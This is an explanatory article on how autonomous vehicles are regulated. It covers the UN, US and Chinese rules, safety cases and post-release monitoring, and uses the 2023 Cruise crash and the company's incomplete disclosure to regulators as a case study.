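The UN rules of June 2026 are two closely matched texts under separate treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries in the 1958 treaty, most of which use type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes countries with other systems, such as the United States.

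Under the January draft of the global regulation, an automated driving system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and when it cannot avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity", as quoted in the law firm Sidley's guide *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft sets no numerical limits for driving performance. According to UNECE, Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's management, its safety case and monitoring after release. This approach makes it harder for a company to tune a car to a known test, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the evidence.

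The first requirement is a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding hazards, deciding when software is ready and acting on problems. Auditors check the company rather than the car, so they might ask who can stop a release or trace how the company handled an old complaint from a test driver. Such auditors could have questioned Uber's decision, made before the Tempe crash, to put one person instead of two in each test car.

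The company must also show that its tests are credible, which is hardest for simulation. Suppose the real taxi, in twenty track tests, needs up to 1.5 metres more to stop than the simulator predicted. A simulated run in which the taxi stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian then doesn't show that the real taxi would stop in time. A late amendment requires manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Results from a simulator checked only on dry roads should not count as evidence about rain.

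The company compiles this evidence into a safety case, which must show that the taxi is free of unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The authority can question the argument, ask for demonstrations or order further tests.

Once the taxis are in use, the company must monitor them. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists the events the company must report, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the design domain. It must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Each vehicle also needs a data recorder and a way for the company to switch off automated driving remotely. The rules assume that a car's software does not keep learning while it drives, since it could then become different from the version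 the authority examined.

### When the UN rules take effect

A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. That is later than the date in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month. The regulation will bind the treaty's members, which include the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea, except any that object or give notice that they will not apply it. Members that apply it will generally have to accept each other's approvals.

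Until then, no company can hold an approval under Regulation 185. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

Global Technical Regulation 26 binds manufacturers only through national law, and the United States, Canada and China each have to decide how much of it to adopt. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it cannot adopt the text must tell the UN forum why. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the regulation into its own rules, though American officials may still borrow its ideas.

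Governments were already proposing repairs in October. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists several:

- Britain pointed out that some requirements come with no method for assessing them, and that some assessments match no requirement.
- The European Commission wanted manufacturers to have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.
- Britain also suggested considering rules for what a car does when the remote support it expects does not arrive.
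- Japan asked how to assess systems in which a single neural network does the whole driving task, because investigators may be unable to work out why such a system made a mistake.

The Commission is also looking for warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt. It tested two of them on American driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.88 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.83. These records come from human drivers, so the same signs may work less well for autonomous cars.

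Amendments will take years. Seven members, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed a timetable in November that would have the last drafts ready by January 2029, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). This guide is useful, but its compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative.

### A small safety case

A full safety case contains a great many claims. The imaginary company might argue for one of them like this:

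| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After hitting a person, the taxi stays still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath |
| Argument | Sensors detect the impact, the software locks the brakes, and only a remote assistant who has checked the cameras can release them |
| Evidence | In 600 staged collisions with dummies, the taxi detected every impact and stayed still |
| Doubt | In every test, the dummy was standing upright in front of the taxi |

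The evidence looks strong at first. With no failures in 600 tests, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.5%:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ 600 = 0.5%

If the fleet hit 20 people a year, it would on average drag someone at most about once every ten years. But this figure applies only to collisions like those in the tests. If another car knocks a person sideways into the taxi's path, the sensors may register a different pattern of impact, and the 600 successes provide little evidence of what the taxi would do next.

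Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim. The company can answer this one by testing the taxi in side impacts and with dummies lying on the road, or by adding a sensor under the taxi. It could also make the taxi lock its brakes after any contact, but then a taxi that brushed against a shopping bag would block the lane until an assistant was free. An assessor might also question whether the cameras show the space under the taxi. If they don't, the assistant could release the brakes while someone is still under it.

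Two documents help companies do this work thoroughly. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must cover. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the company must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements that show whether the argument still holds on the road. For example, the imaginary company could inspect its taxis for scratches that no sensor had recorded. If it found many, the taxis would be missing impacts, which would cast doubt on the claim about locking the brakes.

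ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives more guidance on how to build the car, covering the design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It draws together work that companies already do under ISO 26262, which addresses malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which addresses inadequate designs. A developer might use ISO/TS 5083 to plan its work and UL 4600 to look for gaps in the resulting safety argument. Neither sets an acceptable number of deaths or injuries, and following both does not prove that a car is safe.

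### American powers after release

The United States relies mainly on recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, within five working days, and must fix the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate, demand documents and order a recall, although manufacturers usually agree to one first. It does not have to show that the car broke a specific standard, so it can order a recall over how an automated system drives even though no federal standard covers this.

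NHTSA relies partly on crash reports to find defects. Its Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report crashes in which automated driving was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. At first, they had to report the most serious crashes within a day and send an update after ten days. Since June 2025 they have had five days for the first report. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to continue the reporting for three more years, with requirements it described as streamlined. The order covers only crashes, so it would not have required Waymo to report driving into a closed lane without hitting anything.

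Exemptions cover cars that do not meet the existing standards, some of which assume a driver with a brake pedal and mirrors. The main kind lets a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, usually if it can show that they are as safe as compliant ones. In 2022 Amazon's Zoox, instead of seeking an exemption, certified that its taxi met the standards even though it had no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA began examining that claim in 2023. In August 2025 the regulator closed the inquiry and gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides. Zoox had to remove its statements that the taxi complied, and it sought a further exemption to run a commercial service.

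Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, came under investigation in 2026. There is a legal question about whether a car without pedals satisfies a standard written for cars with them, but the answer has very little to do with whether the car gives way to cyclists. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes the agency's review of how 81 of its standards apply to unusual designs. Updating these standards would remove an obstacle for manufacturers but would not add any check on how the cars drive.

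State permits partly fill that gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public use, and another agency licenses passenger services. At each stage, officials can question a company and stop it if its answers are inadequate. Other states require much less. Texas did not pass a law requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless cars until 2025.

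Federal policy is still unsettled. The Trump administration has been developing binding rules, and NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. The proposed topics for the guidance include safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, so final guidance is probably a long way off. In Congress, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. According to Sidley, the bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. If the bill ended state permits before federal officials began examining driving software, the United States would lose its main check before release.

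### China's mandatory standard

China published its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, it replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, but not automated parking. New vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

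The standard has much in common with the UN rules. Manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety file, and their cars must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that they must also test in simulation, on closed sites and on roads. The official inspection combines a review of the company's documents with tests to verify them. China's representative told the UN forum in January that the national rule would add more detailed provisions to the UN draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

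When something goes wrong, a Level 4 car has to switch on its hazard lights and stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its own lane, depending on how severe the failure is. This does not rule out stopping in live traffic, but a manufacturer would find that harder to defend if the car could have reached the kerb. Shanghai's local rules also require the company to send someone to a driverless test car within 15 minutes if the car cannot move. Better driving software alone cannot meet this requirement, because it depends on the company's staff.

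A draft revision of China's road traffic law, published in August, would require each automated vehicle to pass a test of its compliance with traffic rules before the manufacturer could produce or import it. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible unless it could prove that the automated system was not involved. The test method is also still a draft, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

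Few models have been through the existing approval process, so it is too early to judge how strictly officials will apply the new standard or how often they will reject a model. In 2025, China gave conditional approval to two Level 3 models (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*).

### What Cruise left out

The imaginary taxi's flaw is based on a real crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by General Motors' Cruise. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

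Cruise staff met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 of the company's employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. Staff tried to play the full video and relied on it to show what had happened. In some meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen the video only up to the car's first stop, and had learned from another agency that the car then moved again. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

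Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to NHTSA. Its driverless cars kept carrying passengers for about three weeks with no change to how they responded to a collision. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change that response, and estimated that a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise was paying for the investigation, so this conclusion calls for some caution. In 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal inquiry, and agreed to pay $500,000. It also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. These sums were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions of dollars. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and General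 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

In the first days after the crash, regulators depended almost entirely on Cruise for information, because the woman was in hospital, the driver who had hit her first had fled, and Cruise had the car, the video and the sensor records. Unless regulators knew that the car had moved a second time, they had no reason to ask why.

Approval before sale also depends on the manufacturer being honest with officials. American aviation officials approved the Boeing 737 MAX before any airline flew it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived officials about flight-control software that was later involved in two fatal crashes.

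Regulators can reduce this dependence by getting records directly. The UN rules require a recorder whose data officials can retrieve in standard formats, although the manufacturer still supplies the information needed to interpret the data. In September 2026, China's highest court issued guidance that allows courts to demand "true and complete" driving data from manufacturers and operators after a crash. Such records would have shown that the Cruise car moved again, even if its staff didn't mention it.

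### Self-written arguments, late recalls and slow approvals

Critics of safety cases object that companies write their own. Nobody outside the company knows the system well enough to write one, but people who have spent years building a car tend to look for evidence that it works. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years.

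The Nimrod had independent advisers too, so hiring an outside assessor is not enough. The assessor needs time, access to the test results and a reason to look for defeaters, and should not lose future work by finding them. Regulators also need engineers who can argue with a company's engineers as equals. Publishing the main claims and their evidence would let universities, insurers and rival companies look for gaps without seeing the source code. A company might still object that rivals could learn from its tests, but that would be partly a benefit.

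The objection to recalls is that somebody may have to get hurt first. Herzberg's death and the Cruise crash both support it. But testing before approval would miss many rare flaws as well. Suppose a flaw causes a crash once in 10 million miles, the more frequent end of Cruise's estimate, and a company drives 1 million test miles before release:

chance of seeing the flaw = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ 10) ≈ 10%

A fleet that drives 16 million miles a month, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would encounter the same flaw about once every three weeks. Approval therefore cannot replace monitoring and recalls, but an assessor can expose a flaw without any driving by asking a good question. Asking Cruise how its cars knew that nobody was underneath before they pulled over might have revealed the problem.

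Strict approval can also lead to deaths through delay, as the RAND study of early release argued, and the UN rules took about ten years to agree. A regulator could begin by allowing 100 taxis, rather than waiting for perfect evidence or admitting any car whose manufacturer vouches for it. If each taxi drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 5 million miles and have about a 40% chance of revealing the once-in-10-million-mile flaw in its first year. With 10,000 taxis, the same flaw would cause about 50 crashes a year if nobody fixed it.

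Requiring approval for software updates can also delay repairs. If an authority took two months to examine an update that stopped cars from driving into work zones, the company would have to leave the flaw in place or keep its cars off those roads. But skipping the examination is risky because updates can introduce faults, as one did with Waymo's school-bus fault. A sensible rule would let a company restrict its cars immediately without approval, and require a short review of urgent repairs before they reach the whole fleet.
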